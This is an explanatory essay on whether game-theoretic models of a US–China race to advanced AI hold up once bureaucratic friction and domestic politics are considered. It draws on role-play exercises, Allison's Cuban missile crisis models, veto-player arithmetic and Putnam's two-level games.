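# Bureaucratic friction and domestic politics in simulated state decisions on advanced AI

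## What does a model with one player per state assume, and what does role-play change?

Researchers have little historical evidence about how governments might handle advanced artificial intelligence (AI), so many simulate the decisions. Some build a game-theoretic model in which two states, usually the United States and China, each choose between developing AI carefully and rushing, and a table of payoffs determines which pairs of choices would last. Others run a role-play exercise (also called a tabletop exercise), a facilitated session in which people act as governments, officials or companies facing an unfolding scenario.

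The mathematical models treat a state as a unitary actor, meaning one decision-maker with one consistent ranking of outcomes. In some role-play exercises, several people play a single state. One is the president, another is the defence secretary and another runs an AI company, and they argue, delay and bargain before the state acts. Actual governments work more like this, which is much of the appeal of these exercises. But the players' disagreements may result from how the organisers wrote the roles and rules, in which case they are evidence about the exercise rather than about the US or Chinese government.

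### A two-state race as a table of payoffs

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the US research organisation RAND, sets out a model simple enough to work through by hand. In the model, exactly one of two countries will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economic and military tasks. Each country chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. This section calls these choices restraining and racing, though a country that restrains still develops AGI at a careful pace.

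Now add some illustrative numbers. Building AGI first is worth 10 to a country, and coming second is worth 2, because the loser can still adopt the technology. Two countries that make the same choice have equal chances of being first, while a country that races alone wins three times in four. If either one races, both pay a cost for the added danger of accident, misuse or war. The formulas of Abraham and colleagues then give these expected payoffs to each country:

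| What the two countries do | Payoff if the shared cost is 1 | Payoff if the shared cost is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 6 | 6 |
| This country races alone | 7 | 5 |
| Both race | 5 | 3 |
| This country restrains alone | 3 | 1 |

With a cost of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each by holding back.

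If the cost rises to 3, the United States does better to restrain if China restrains (6 against 5) and better to race if China races (3 against 1). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag only if everyone keeps to the plan, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. It has two Nash equilibria, which are pairs of choices where neither side gains by changing its choice alone: both restrain, or both race. The switch between the two games comes at a cost of 2 because that is how much a country gains, before the cost, by racing against a restrained rival. Racing raises its chance of winning by 25 percentage points, and winning is worth 8 more than losing.

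In the stag hunt, whether a country should restrain depends on how much it trusts its rival to do the same. With a shared cost of 3, it should restrain only if it thinks the chance of its rival restraining is above two thirds. At a cost of 6, that threshold falls to one third. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, base much of their case for a US–Chinese agreement on this relationship between cost and trust. They think the dangers of a race to superintelligence (AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks) are so large that even quite imperfect verification would be good enough.

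### What the table takes for granted

This calculation treats the United States as a single player. The solution holds only if each country has one ranking of outcomes, makes its choice immediately, carries it out perfectly, and keeps its promises whoever is in office.

The assumption that each state has a single ranking of outcomes matters most. Katzke and Futerman count damage to American democracy among the dangers of winning the race, because superintelligence would give the few people who control it a decisive advantage over the rest of the country. They treat that as a loss to the United States, but the company or security agency holding the controls might see it as a gain. A single payoff for the United States cannot represent both views.

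Abraham and colleagues also assume that governments guide what firms do and that companies follow the national priority. In their model, no agency delays a decision with an eight-month review, and no laboratory quietly carries on as before. They acknowledge these simplifications and say a later model could, among other things, stagger government decisions and add private firms as players.

In a second version of the model, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, instead of only once, and earn a smaller return from ordinary AI progress while they wait. Restraint can then hold under a "grim trigger", an arrangement in which one breach leads both countries to race from then on. It works if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and joint restraint yields more in the meantime than joint racing. But the players must also remember the bargain and still be willing to punish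 a breach years later, and an elected government may not last that long. In the one-round stag hunt with a cost of 3, if Beijing fully trusts the sitting US president but sees a 40 percent chance that a successor will drop the agreement before AGI arrives, its confidence in American restraint is 60 percent. That is below the two thirds it needs, so it should race even though the payoffs are the same.

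AI race models have long used unitary actors. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a contest among teams, each of which maximises its own expected utility. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The probability of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. Enmity measures how much a team minds losing. At 0, the team does not care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

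When two teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and capability varies over the same range as safety, the formulas give a 50 percent chance of disaster at enmity 1 and no chance at enmity one half. Full knowledge of each other's capability raises the risk at enmity 1 to two thirds, which is the paper's best-known result. The model gives each team a single enmity value, but a defence ministry and a trade ministry in the same government could easily differ as much as 1 and one half, and the model provides no way to decide which value counts.

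Recent work still models each state as one player. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage, then adds repetition, preemptive strikes and shared risks, with the United States and China as the two primary actors throughout. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026), a state that sufficiently fears losing control of the AI will pause even while its rival races, which cannot happen in the table above. The thresholds for pausing can be roughly calculated from the paper's formulas for evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, using the higher of the two plotted levels of technological uncertainty. A state matches its rival's pause once it rates the catastrophe of losing control at about 0.76 times the value of a safe win, and pauses alone at about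 2.2 times.

The key variable in that model is how bad each state believes the catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues cite expert letters, opinion polls, a 2023 US executive order and new AI safety institutes as signs that this estimate is rising. But polls measure citizens' worry, and domestic politics determines how that worry affects the state's estimate. Roussel and colleagues concede that they leave domestic politics out. Real policy, they write, involves "countless nested games" inside each country, and a party trying to hold on to the US presidency may make short-term choices that contradict the country's long-term interest.

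The payoff table is still useful. Anyone can solve it in a few minutes and get the same answer as everyone else, which isn't possible with role-play. It also isolates incentives. Abraham and colleagues wanted policymakers to be able to separate the risks of the technology itself from the risks of rivalry, which an agreement might remove. With the numbers used here, the table narrows a vague dispute about whether to race to the question of whether the shared cost is above 2. Roussel and colleagues add that each complication can make a model harder to understand and less widely applicable.

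Treating a state as one player is safest when the payoffs are so lopsided that every office in its government would make the same choice. The assumption is weakest when offices would choose differently and nobody can quickly overrule the rest. The political scientist Graham Allison's alternatives to the unitary actor address that situation, as does Robert Putnam's "win-set", the set of international agreements that could win the necessary approval at home.

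### How a role-play exercise works

In a role-play exercise, people make the decisions that a model would derive from payoffs. Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2020), in *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, describe a game they had tested at more than 30 events, with 3 to 70 participants each. The more structured version has eight roles: the president and defence minister of China, the president and defense secretary of the United States, and the chief executive and head of the AI laboratory at both Tencent and Alphabet. Players receive briefing sheets on their organisation and their character. Each government therefore has two players instead of one, and its leading company has two more.

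A game typically runs for four to eight turns, each representing a year or two. In each turn, the players negotiate, then commit to private and public actions. The facilitator, who runs the session, decides what each action leads to, sometimes using a random number generator, and opens the next turn with an update on the state of the world. In the structured version, dice determine whether research succeeds, with one die for each unit of "talent" a player assigns to a project. In a debrief after the game, the facilitator reveals anything still hidden, and the players judge how well their roles did against their goals and record any disagreement with how actions were chosen or resolved.

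The organisers' instructions also cause some of the surprises in a role-play game. Avin and colleagues asked players for actions that were realistic but not overly conservative, and suggested that one action in ten should be something the player thinks only 10 percent likely.

Wargame designers have several ways of deciding the results of players' actions, which they call adjudication. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, note that one facilitator can often manage a whole tabletop exercise. Designers who worry about objectivity may appoint separate adjudicators, known as a white cell, and others use a matrix to weigh an action against the resources behind it. The simplest discussion games often need no adjudication, because the players' decisions don't affect what happens next.

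*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a much lighter format used at RAND. Ten to sixteen people spend two hours as the Principals Committee, the National Security Council's cabinet-level committee, which advises the US president. The facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and nobody plays China. An expert briefs the players on a crisis, and they debate courses of action while notetakers record the discussion. A second turn, also prepared in advance, usually brings worse news, and at the end the players look back at their first answers.

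Avin and colleagues, following the policy scholar Edward Parson, say role-play suits problems where the outcome depends on several agents' interacting decisions, where the available choices are unclear, and where many complex organisations may have to work together. A payoff table represents interaction well, but its designer has to fix the choices beforehand, and it leaves out organisations. Avin and colleagues also cite forecasting research in which people who acted out a conflict predicted the real decisions much better than people who only tried to imagine themselves in the other side's position. This is encouraging, but the research tested only the decisions the parties reached, and the quarrels that led to those decisions in the role-plays could still have been quite unlike the real ones.

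### Where the friction comes from

Bureaucratic friction means the disputes, delays and diluted decisions that arise because several offices share authority, as when a defence department holds up a commerce department's plan. Domestic politics means pressure on a government from elections, legislatures, courts, companies and the public, such as a senator's threat to block a treaty.

Both can enter an exercise through the players, the rules or the scenario. Here is an invented case. China offers mutual inspection of large data centres, and the organisers later write that internal opposition delayed the American reply. Any of the following could lie behind that sentence:

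- Friction from players: the people playing the commerce and defense secretaries fall out over whether inspectors would see trade secrets, and the turn ends before they settle it. Nothing in their briefing sheets told them to object.
- Friction from rules: the American players agree within a minute. The rulebook then requires a die roll to stand for the Senate's consent, with a four or higher needed to pass, and they roll a two.
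- Friction from the scenario: the players open their next briefing and read that the Commerce Department and the Pentagon have split over inspections and put off the reply for six months.

The quarrel between the two secretaries is the only finding that emerged from the session itself. The die causes a delay half the time, however well the players negotiate, so the delay reflects the odds the designers gave the Senate. The split in the briefing is a premise of the exercise. A design artifact is a result that comes from how an exercise is built rather than from the situation it represents.

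Rules and briefings can still contain real knowledge. A designer who has studied the Senate may estimate its behaviour better than eight players improvising, but that estimate needs its own evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising, the later form of the game that Avin and colleagues described, a US attempt to nationalise an AI company can trigger an extra check that represents opposition in Congress. A failed check is a result of the game's rules, so it is not independent evidence about Congress.

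Mixed cases are harder to classify. If the commerce secretary's role sheet includes an instruction to protect American companies from foreign inspectors, the player who objects chooses the words but follows an instruction someone else wrote. A facilitator who announces that "your agencies need more time" has made a rule on the spot, whether or not it is in the rulebook. Classifying these cases requires the role sheets, the rules and a record of who said what. The debrief also helps, at least when players write down which of the facilitator's rulings they thought were wrong.

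## Why might a government of many offices decide differently from a single actor?

Judging whether the friction in an exercise is realistic requires some idea of how friction changes decisions in real governments. Political scientists have argued about this for more than fifty years, and much of the argument goes back to the American response to the Cuban Missile Crisis. On 14 October 1962, a U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy put about fifteen advisers on an Executive Committee, or ExCom, to consider the response, and on 22 October he announced a naval blockade of the island. Allison (1969), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, explained the blockade in three ways, each based on a different idea of what a government is.

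### One blockade, three explanations

Allison's rational actor model treats the United States as a single actor choosing the best of several options. During the Cuban missile crisis, the ExCom discussed six: doing nothing, diplomatic pressure, a secret approach to Fidel Castro, an invasion, a "surgical" air strike on the missile sites alone, and a blockade. The blockade was firmer than a protest and less likely than a strike to start a war. It left the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, to decide whether his ships would risk a clash, and any clash would happen in the Caribbean, where American conventional forces were much stronger. Under this model, an analyst has explained the blockade once they have found the goal it served best. Allison thought most people writing on foreign policy reasoned this way, usually without acknowledging it. A payoff table is a numerical version of the same approach.

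The organisational process model starts from the fact that presidents can order only what some large organisation already knows how to do. Kennedy and most of the ExCom at first preferred an air strike, and they left its details to the Air Force. The planners adapted an existing plan for a massive attack on Cuba, and their version covered the missile sites, storage depots, airports and the artillery facing the American base at Guantánamo. This bewildered the politicians, who had asked for something small. American manuals also classed the Soviet missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed that only extensive bombing would work, and the surgical strike was ruled out. In the second week, a closer look showed that the missiles were mobile only "in the sense that small houses are mobile", because moving and reassembling one took six days. The surgical strike became an option again, but the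 blockade was already under way.

In the governmental politics model, the blockade came out of bargaining among people with different views and unequal power. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, first argued that the missiles hardly changed the military balance. When he realised that President Kennedy would insist on a strong response, he settled on the blockade as a fallback. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, objected that a surprise attack would be Pearl Harbor in reverse, and the president's counsel, Theodore Sorensen, sided with them. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, CIA director John McCone and Secretary of State Dean Rusk favoured the strike. Allison argues that who was in each camp mattered as well as what they argued, because the president most trusted the men who wanted the blockade. The Air Force's mistaken estimate then gave those men their best argument. Robert Kennedy later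 said that fourteen people were involved, and that if any of six of them had been president, the world might have blown up.

These explanations can all be partly true, but they differ about what would have changed the outcome. If the rational actor model is right, changing it would have required different American goals or risks. If the organisational account is right, a different word in a manual might have been enough, and if the political account is right, a different defense secretary might have been. Allison called his three accounts exercises in generating hypotheses, and they don't test which of these changes would have mattered.

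Allison also found that the Navy may not have carried out a direct order from Kennedy, even on a matter this important. Kennedy told the Navy to draw the blockade line closer to Cuba so that Khrushchev would have more time to think. Allison used the place and time at which American sailors boarded the first ship to calculate that the Navy had probably stayed on its original arc, 500 miles from the island's eastern tip. He admitted that parts of this reconstruction were speculative.

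### Where you stand depends on where you sit

The governmental politics model is best known for the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit", which Allison credits to the political scientist Don K. Price. It means that an official's job predicts their opinion. An organisation recruits and rewards people who share its outlook, and it controls much of the information that reaches its chief. The chief must also sometimes fight for the organisation to keep the loyalty of its staff. In a dispute over the B-36 bomber, for example, an admiral called the plane a bad gamble and the Air Force secretary praised it, as their jobs would predict.

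That example is about money, and Allison claimed the saying was highly reliable only for "large classes of issues" such as budgets and procurement. Elsewhere, he wrote, officials filter the pressures of the job through the "baggage" they bring to it, including old commitments and personal debts.

Krasner (1972), in *Are Bureaucracies Important?*, thought officials' positions depended almost entirely on the beliefs and values they brought to office. In the ExCom during the Cuban missile crisis, the secretary of defense was among the least warlike members. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who favoured the air strike, headed no department at the time. In the Vietnam debates of 1966 and 1967, the secretary of defense argued for diplomacy while the secretary of state supported the military. These cases show that the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit" has exceptions at the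 highest level, but a few famous examples can't show how common the exceptions are.

A role sheet that tells the defence minister to favour force and the foreign minister to favour talks has the saying built in.

### Three offices and no majority

Offices that want different things can produce a result that no unitary actor would. Suppose a government must decide what to do about exports of a sensitive machine tool. It can license sales case by case, ban them, or hold off while it negotiates a common rule with other supplier countries. Three offices have equal votes, and they rank the options like this:

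| Office | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce | Licensing | Negotiating | Banning |
| Defence | Banning | Licensing | Negotiating |
| Foreign ministry | Negotiating | Banning | Licensing |

Each ranking makes sense. Commerce wants sales and expects a negotiated rule to allow more of them than a ban would. Defence wants a ban, but would rather vet each sale than wait months for foreign governments to agree on a rule. The foreign ministry wants a negotiated rule, and a ban would at least give it something to offer in later negotiations.

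Whichever option the government picks, two of the three offices would prefer a different one. Commerce and defence prefer licensing to negotiating, commerce and the foreign ministry prefer negotiating to banning, and defence and the foreign ministry prefer banning to licensing.

No payoff table can represent this government as one player. The table would have to give licensing a higher payoff than negotiating, negotiating a higher payoff than banning, and banning a higher payoff than licensing, which is impossible. Each of the three offices has consistent preferences, and the inconsistency appears only when their votes are combined.

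In practice, the chair of the meeting decides the outcome by keeping the favoured option out of the first vote. If the first vote is licensing against negotiating, licensing wins and then loses to banning. A chair who wants licensing can instead start with negotiating against banning, and one who wants negotiating can start with banning against licensing.

This works only if the offices vote naively. If commerce looks ahead, it sees that a first-round win for licensing leads to a ban, so it votes for negotiating instead, and negotiating goes on to win. The order of votes still determines the result, but the chair needs a different order to get the same option.

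Cycles like this require a particular pattern of disagreement. If each office ranked the three options at random, a cycle would occur in only one case in 18. The cycle here disappears if defence ranks negotiating above licensing, perhaps because it sees the options as running from lax to strict with negotiation in the middle. Negotiating then beats both alternatives. A divided government can therefore still have a stable majority, and an organiser who reports deadlock should be able to show the rankings that produced it.

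Cabinets seldom vote on foreign policy, but control of the agenda still matters because a leader can choose only among the options presented. In *The Role of Advisors*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues list it as one of three ways advisers influence leaders, along with counsel and political pressure. The Air Force influenced the ExCom this way in October 1962, apparently without intending to, when its estimate removed the surgical strike from the options under consideration.

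### Five offices and a long wait

Offices can also slow a decision they all expect to accept. Suppose a draft policy needs the approval of five offices. Each is a veto player, meaning a person or body that must consent to a change of policy. In any turn, each office has a 0.7 chance of approving, whatever the others do. A single office with the same chance would take 1.4 turns on average to approve.

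If five offices each have a 0.7 chance of approving in a given turn, and all five must approve in the same turn, the chance of success is 0.7^5, or about 0.17 per turn. The average wait is 1/0.17, or about 6 turns. The offices could need to approve in the same turn if every refusal leads to a new draft, which those that had already agreed must review again.

The wait is much shorter if each office's approval stands once given. By the end of the second turn, each office has a 0.91 chance of having approved, and the chance that all five have done so is 0.62. The government waits only for its slowest office, so the average wait falls to about 2.4 turns. The slowest procedure is to send the draft to at most one new office per turn, and only after the previous office has approved it.

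| Approval rule | Chance of approval in the first turn | Average wait in turns | Chance of no decision after six turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One office decides | 70% | 1.4 | under 0.1% |
| Five offices, approvals stand | 17% | 2.4 | 0.4% |
| Five offices, all in the same turn | 17% | 5.9 | 33% |
| Five offices, one after another | 0% | 7.1 | 58% |

The offices are equally willing in every row, so the differences come only from the procedure. A six-turn exercise would show either almost no paralysis or a great deal of it, depending on a rule the organisers might not have thought much about.

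Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky made a related calculation in their 1973 study of a federal agency's programme in Oakland, California. Their model multiplies the chances of all the separate approvals that a programme needs. *Improbable Implementation* (Alexander 1989) describes the result as a paradox, because the product is so low that it is hard to explain how any federal programme succeeds. In an invented example, a programme that needs 20 approvals, each 95 percent likely, has only a 36 percent chance of getting them all. The 0.17 in the five-office example comes from the same multiplication, but the five offices can try again, so the policy eventually passes after a delay.

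Real officials also try again when an office refuses. Bowen (1982), in *The Pressman-Wildavsky Paradox*, used other rules of probability to reach a much more hopeful conclusion, and recommended tactics such as persistence, putting several clearances into one package, starting a bandwagon, and asking for less. Persistence alone raises the chance of full approval in the invented programme from 36 to 95 percent if each of the 20 offices gets a second chance to say yes. A bandwagon works because the offices no longer decide independently. If all five offices in the earlier example followed the same signal from the president, they would approve together 70 percent of the time, and the government would be as quick as a single office.

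The missile crisis included a real delay of this kind. On 4 October 1962, an interagency committee decided to send a U-2 over western Cuba, but the flight that found the missiles took place ten days later. Allison blames a dispute over jurisdiction, in which the Air Force and the CIA spent five days arguing about whose pilots should fly while the State Department pressed for something less risky, such as drones. Krasner agrees that the dispute took five days but attributes the other five to an engine failure on 9 October and bad weather. Allison had also heard of the engine failure, but says a second round of the dispute followed it and ended with Air Force pilots learning to fly CIA planes. Even with interviews and a large public record, the two scholars disagree about whether bureaucratic friction caused half of the delay or most of it.

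### Can the president simply decide?

Krasner's main objection is that a voting cycle or a series of vetoes matters only if nobody can overrule the offices, and in American foreign policy the president usually can. Presidents choose department heads, decide whose advice they hear, influence budgets, and can dismiss people who keep disagreeing. Robert Kennedy's job gave him no claim to a role in the Cuban missile crisis, but he was at the centre of it because his brother wanted him there. After a missile shot down a U-2 over Cuba on 27 October, the ExCom decided to bomb an anti-aircraft missile base, but the president refused.

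Krasner thinks the most important choice of the crisis was to rule out both doing nothing and relying on diplomacy. Kennedy made that choice himself, and a president with other values could have chosen differently. Krasner doubts that the Air Force's error mattered much, because Kennedy had learned from the failed Bay of Pigs invasion to distrust military estimates, the comparison with Pearl Harbor troubled him, and a blockade left the air strike available for later. Krasner also worries that if "the machine" makes policy, voters have no reason to punish a president for a bad war.

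He conceded that Allison is more convincing about how governments carry out decisions than about how they reach them, and that agencies can make policy for themselves where the president isn't paying attention. These concessions leave much of Allison's case intact. Kennedy gave the missile crisis nearly all his time for two weeks. Few subjects get that much attention, so the objection should be weakest for slow, technical questions that several departments handle for years before a president looks at them.

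A president cannot remove disagreement just by hiring well. In *Foreign Policy Appointments*, Malis (2024) models a leader who knows that an appointment will affect the advice available in a crisis, how voters judge the leader and how a foreign government behaves. The leader wants both to deter aggression and to get accurate advice, and Malis finds a tension in using appointments to pursue these goals. According to Jost (2025), in *Bureaucratic Influence in International Politics*, how officials influence policy depends on how centralised the decision process is and on what leaders look for when they select people. Both vary between governments, so the dispute between Allison and Krasner looks less like a choice between two theories.

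Another criticism is that the models are too loose to be right or wrong. Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, examined the internal logic of all three and concluded that they need substantial reformulation. Allison had conceded part of this in 1969, when he wrote that his concepts were not specific enough to deduce propositions from. The governmental politics model is the loosest, because it can explain a defense secretary's support for force by his job and his support for talks by his personal baggage. Bernstein, in *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that the 1999 edition of Allison's book, written with Philip Zelikow, still left some of the conceptual problems unresolved.

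The voting and delay examples avoid this vagueness by specifying who has a vote or a veto, what each office wants and what happens after a refusal. But these details are assumptions, so the examples aren't evidence of whether real defence and foreign ministries want different things.

### What the archives show about office and advice

Schub (2022), in *Informing the Leader*, used declassified records to gather what officials told American presidents in 61 Cold War crises, from the Eisenhower administration to Carter's. The collection contains 5,404 statements by 176 speakers, taken from memos to the president and records of meetings the president attended. Schub sorted 475 passages by hand, by whether they concerned an adversary's military strength or its politics, such as its unity and resolve. He then trained a program to sort the rest. In tests, the program matched the hand sorting 88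 percent of the time. He also measured how often officials used words like "possibility" and "approximately", and read the documents to judge whether State Department officials or civilian Defense officials took the more aggressive line in each crisis.

The information officials gave clearly depended on their office. State Department officials talked more about the adversary's politics than others did, especially compared with Defense officials and the Joint Chiefs. After North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane, Defense's advice scored 0.35 on a scale where 1 is the most political, while the State Department's scored 0.89. State officials also sounded less certain. Words expressing uncertainty made up 5.6 percent of what they said, compared with 5.0 percent elsewhere. Schub attributes this mainly to politics being harder to observe than tanks and missiles.

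An official's office did not predict which policy they would recommend. Defense civilians were more aggressive in 30 percent of the crises, State officials were more aggressive in 25 percent, and the two groups did not really differ in nearly half. In 1969, Secretary of State William Rogers opposed bombing Cambodia and Defense Secretary Melvin Laird approved. Three years later, Laird opposed using B-52 bombers against industrial sites in Hanoi and Haiphong, and Rogers accepted it.

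This is strong evidence against a simple reading of the saying, but it doesn't cover the Joint Chiefs. Schub left the uniformed military out of the comparison of policies, partly because generals have mixed motives. The test also includes at most 61 crises, so it could miss a modest effect. The saying was always supposed to hold best for budgets, where presidents don't follow every discussion, and Schub thinks it may hold better outside crises.

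An adviser's own outlook, rather than their office, might determine whether they favour force. In *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision Making*, Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024) studied records of 2,685 meetings between presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Because they could not ask the 1,134 participants how hawkish they were, they used Cold War surveys in which other members of the foreign policy elite had answered questions about the use of force and given details of their backgrounds. They fitted a statistical model of how views varied with party, age, education and career, then used it to estimate the views of the people in the meetings.

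In a sample of meetings, participants at the 80th percentile of hawkishness were 72 percent more likely to recommend coercion or conflict than those at the 20th. Of 950 decisions about adversaries, 702 were conflictual, ranging from threats to the use of force. Going from the most dovish mix of advisers to the most hawkish, weighted by how much each one spoke, also more than tripled the expected number of conflictual decisions in a meeting. That estimate controls for the number of people present from the State Department, the Defense Department, the military and the intelligence agencies. The president's own estimated hawkishness had no consistent effect, although eight presidents are too few to settle the matter.

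Advisers' hawkishness varied at least five times as much within administrations as between them. If presidents consistently picked advisers who agreed with them, as Krasner would argue, advisers would differ mostly from one administration to the next. Presidents also seem to have wanted the advice, since about a third of their contributions in a hand-coded sample of meetings asked for information or opinions, and 64 percent of those meetings included some open disagreement.

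The study separates the person from the job less cleanly than these results suggest. Its estimate of each adviser's hawkishness uses military and diplomatic experience, including whether the person was a serving officer or diplomat at the time. Chairmen of the Joint Chiefs generally come out more hawkish than secretaries of state, so some of the apparent personal outlook may come from a career in one organisation. Hawks may also talk more when the world is more dangerous. The researchers adjusted for each meeting's topic and for recent disputes, but records of real meetings can't rule this out the way an experiment could.

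These two studies support giving the foreign and defence ministers in an exercise different information more than they support telling them to want different policies. They also suggest that whether a cabinet agrees may depend on who holds the offices, even when the offices and rules stay the same.

Disagreement among offices can also be useful. *Leaders, Bureaucracy, and Miscalculation in International Crisis*, a 2022 talk at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used data on government institutions worldwide from 1946 to 2015. States that brought bureaucrats into the leader's decisions tended to do better in international crises, contrary to older theories in which bureaucratic advice clouds a leader's judgement. The single actor in a payoff table already knows its options and their value, but a real leader has to learn much of this from the same offices that cause the delay.

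## How do domestic constraints change what two states can agree on?

When a divided government negotiates with another country, its leader needs an agreement that foreigners will sign and that enough people at home will accept. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*, called this a two-level game and pictured the leader at two tables. Foreign leaders sit at the international table, and legislators, party figures, government agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the domestic one. A sensible move at one table, such as raising energy prices to satisfy an ally, can be a bad move at the other.

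Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a stimulus worth 1 percent of national output. President Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices by the end of 1980, and Japan's prime minister, Takeo Fukuda, pledged to aim for 7 percent growth. The governments kept almost all of these promises.

Putnam found that in each country a powerful minority already wanted what the foreigners were demanding. In a model with one player per state, each promise would be represented only as a concession made in return for the others. Officials in Schmidt's own office favoured a stimulus but couldn't overcome opposition from the finance ministry, a coalition partner and the central bank. Schmidt acted reluctant in public and "let himself be pushed". American negotiators sometimes invited their foreign counterparts to press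 the United States harder about its oil imports. Putnam argues that foreign pressure and domestic support were both necessary, though he admits it is hard to establish what would have happened without the summit.

### What determines a win-set

Putnam uses "ratification" for any domestic decision needed to endorse an agreement or carry it out. Examples include the US Senate's two-thirds vote on a treaty and trade unions' decision on whether to cooperate with an austerity programme their government has negotiated with foreign lenders. A country's win-set contains every agreement that would win ratification at home. Both countries have to approve the same text, so a deal is possible only where their win-sets overlap. For the same reason, a legislature that amends an agreement has in effect rejected it, unless the other country accepts the change.

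The size of a win-set depends first on what people at home want and how much power they have. They choose between the proposed agreement and none, so those with the least to lose if there is no agreement are the hardest to persuade. Publicity can shrink a win-set by drawing these people into the debate, which is one reason diplomats value secrecy.

Division at home can make a deal easier. Putnam imagines two possible agreements, A and B. Of the voters at home, 45 percent would accept only A, 45 percent would accept only B, and 10 percent prefer B but would accept either. Either agreement would pass with 55 percent, so the negotiator can sign whichever one the other state prefers. If 90 percent would accept only A, the country is more united, but its negotiator can offer only A.

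Institutions also affect the size of the win-set. A two-thirds ratification rule almost always leaves a smaller win-set than a simple majority, while strong party discipline enlarges the win-set by making a leader's supporters more dependable. Adding a veto player can only shrink the win-set or leave it unchanged.

Negotiators can also try to enlarge their own win-sets. Carter's White House offered wavering senators public works projects and other favours to secure their votes for the Panama Canal treaties. Game theorists call these favours side-payments. A simulation that decides the Senate's vote by die roll usually leaves them out, but a person playing a senator can trade their vote for one.

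### An agreement on inspecting AI training

In this invented example, the United States and China are negotiating what share of their large training runs, the computing jobs that produce the most capable AI models, each will open to the other's inspectors. The US president wants a high share to catch cheating, and would accept anything from 30 to 100 percent. China's leader wants a low share to limit spying, and would accept anything from 0 to 60 percent. If both states are unitary actors, they can agree on anything from 30 to 60 percent. Suppose they settle on the midpoint, 45 percent.

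The example now adds two American veto players, Congress and the AI companies. Congress will reject anything below 50, because its members doubt that a lower figure would catch violations. The companies would block anything above 55 to protect their trade secrets. They have no formal vote, but they could sue, lobby or refuse to open their data centres. The American win-set is now 50 to 55. China's leader would accept any figure in that range, and its midpoint is 52.5. The president has gained 7.5 points without offering China anything in return.

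Then suppose China's security ministry also has a veto and refuses anything above 45. The American win-set starts at 50 and the Chinese one stops at 45, so no deal is possible, although both leaders would still sign anything from 30 to 60.

| | China's leader decides alone | China's security ministry has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| The US president decides alone | 30 to 60, midpoint 45 | 30 to 45, midpoint 37.5 |
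| Congress and US companies have vetoes | 50 to 55, midpoint 52.5 | No deal |

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in 1960 that a negotiator's power often rests on being visibly unable to make concessions. When only the American side has vetoes, the president can truthfully tell China's leader that Congress would reject 45, and China's leader prefers 52.5 to nothing. American officials used this tactic in the Panama Canal talks, when the secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Schelling also warned that a negotiator could end up with a fixed position that the other side is unable to meet, as happens when the security ministry also has a veto.

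The president's gain comes entirely from Congress. If Congress had the only veto, the range would be 50 to 60 and the midpoint 55. If the companies had the only veto, the range would be 30 to 55 and the midpoint 42.5, which is worse for the president than having no constraints at all. Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a smaller win-set can rule out good outcomes as well as bad ones. A domestic veto helps a negotiator when it blocks the concessions the other side wants.

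Each leader does best when only their own side has vetoes, and both do worst when both sides have them. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two people drive towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. Suppose each leader could choose whether to accept domestic vetoes, without knowing the other's choice, and valued every percentage point equally. In one equilibrium, each would accept them half the time, so a quarter of negotiations would fail.

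The table also assumes that both leaders want a deal. A leader is a veto player too, and can refuse an agreement that everyone else would accept. Putnam cites evidence that in 1919 perhaps 80 percent of the American public and of the Senate favoured the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and that Britain and France could accept those reservations. President Woodrow Wilson would not agree to them, and the United States never ratified the treaty.

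### How far Schelling's claim holds

The size of the president's gain depends partly on the assumption that the two sides settle on the midpoint. Many formal models instead use the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the agreement that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. In the inspection example, the president's gain is the distance above 30 and China's is the distance below 60. Without domestic vetoes, the solution is again 45, where the product is 15 × 15, or 225. If Congress insists on at least 50, the solution moves to 50, where the product is 20 × 10, or 200. At 52.5, the product would be only about 169. The president therefore gets 5 points more than without vetoes, rather than the 7.5 more under the midpoint assumption.

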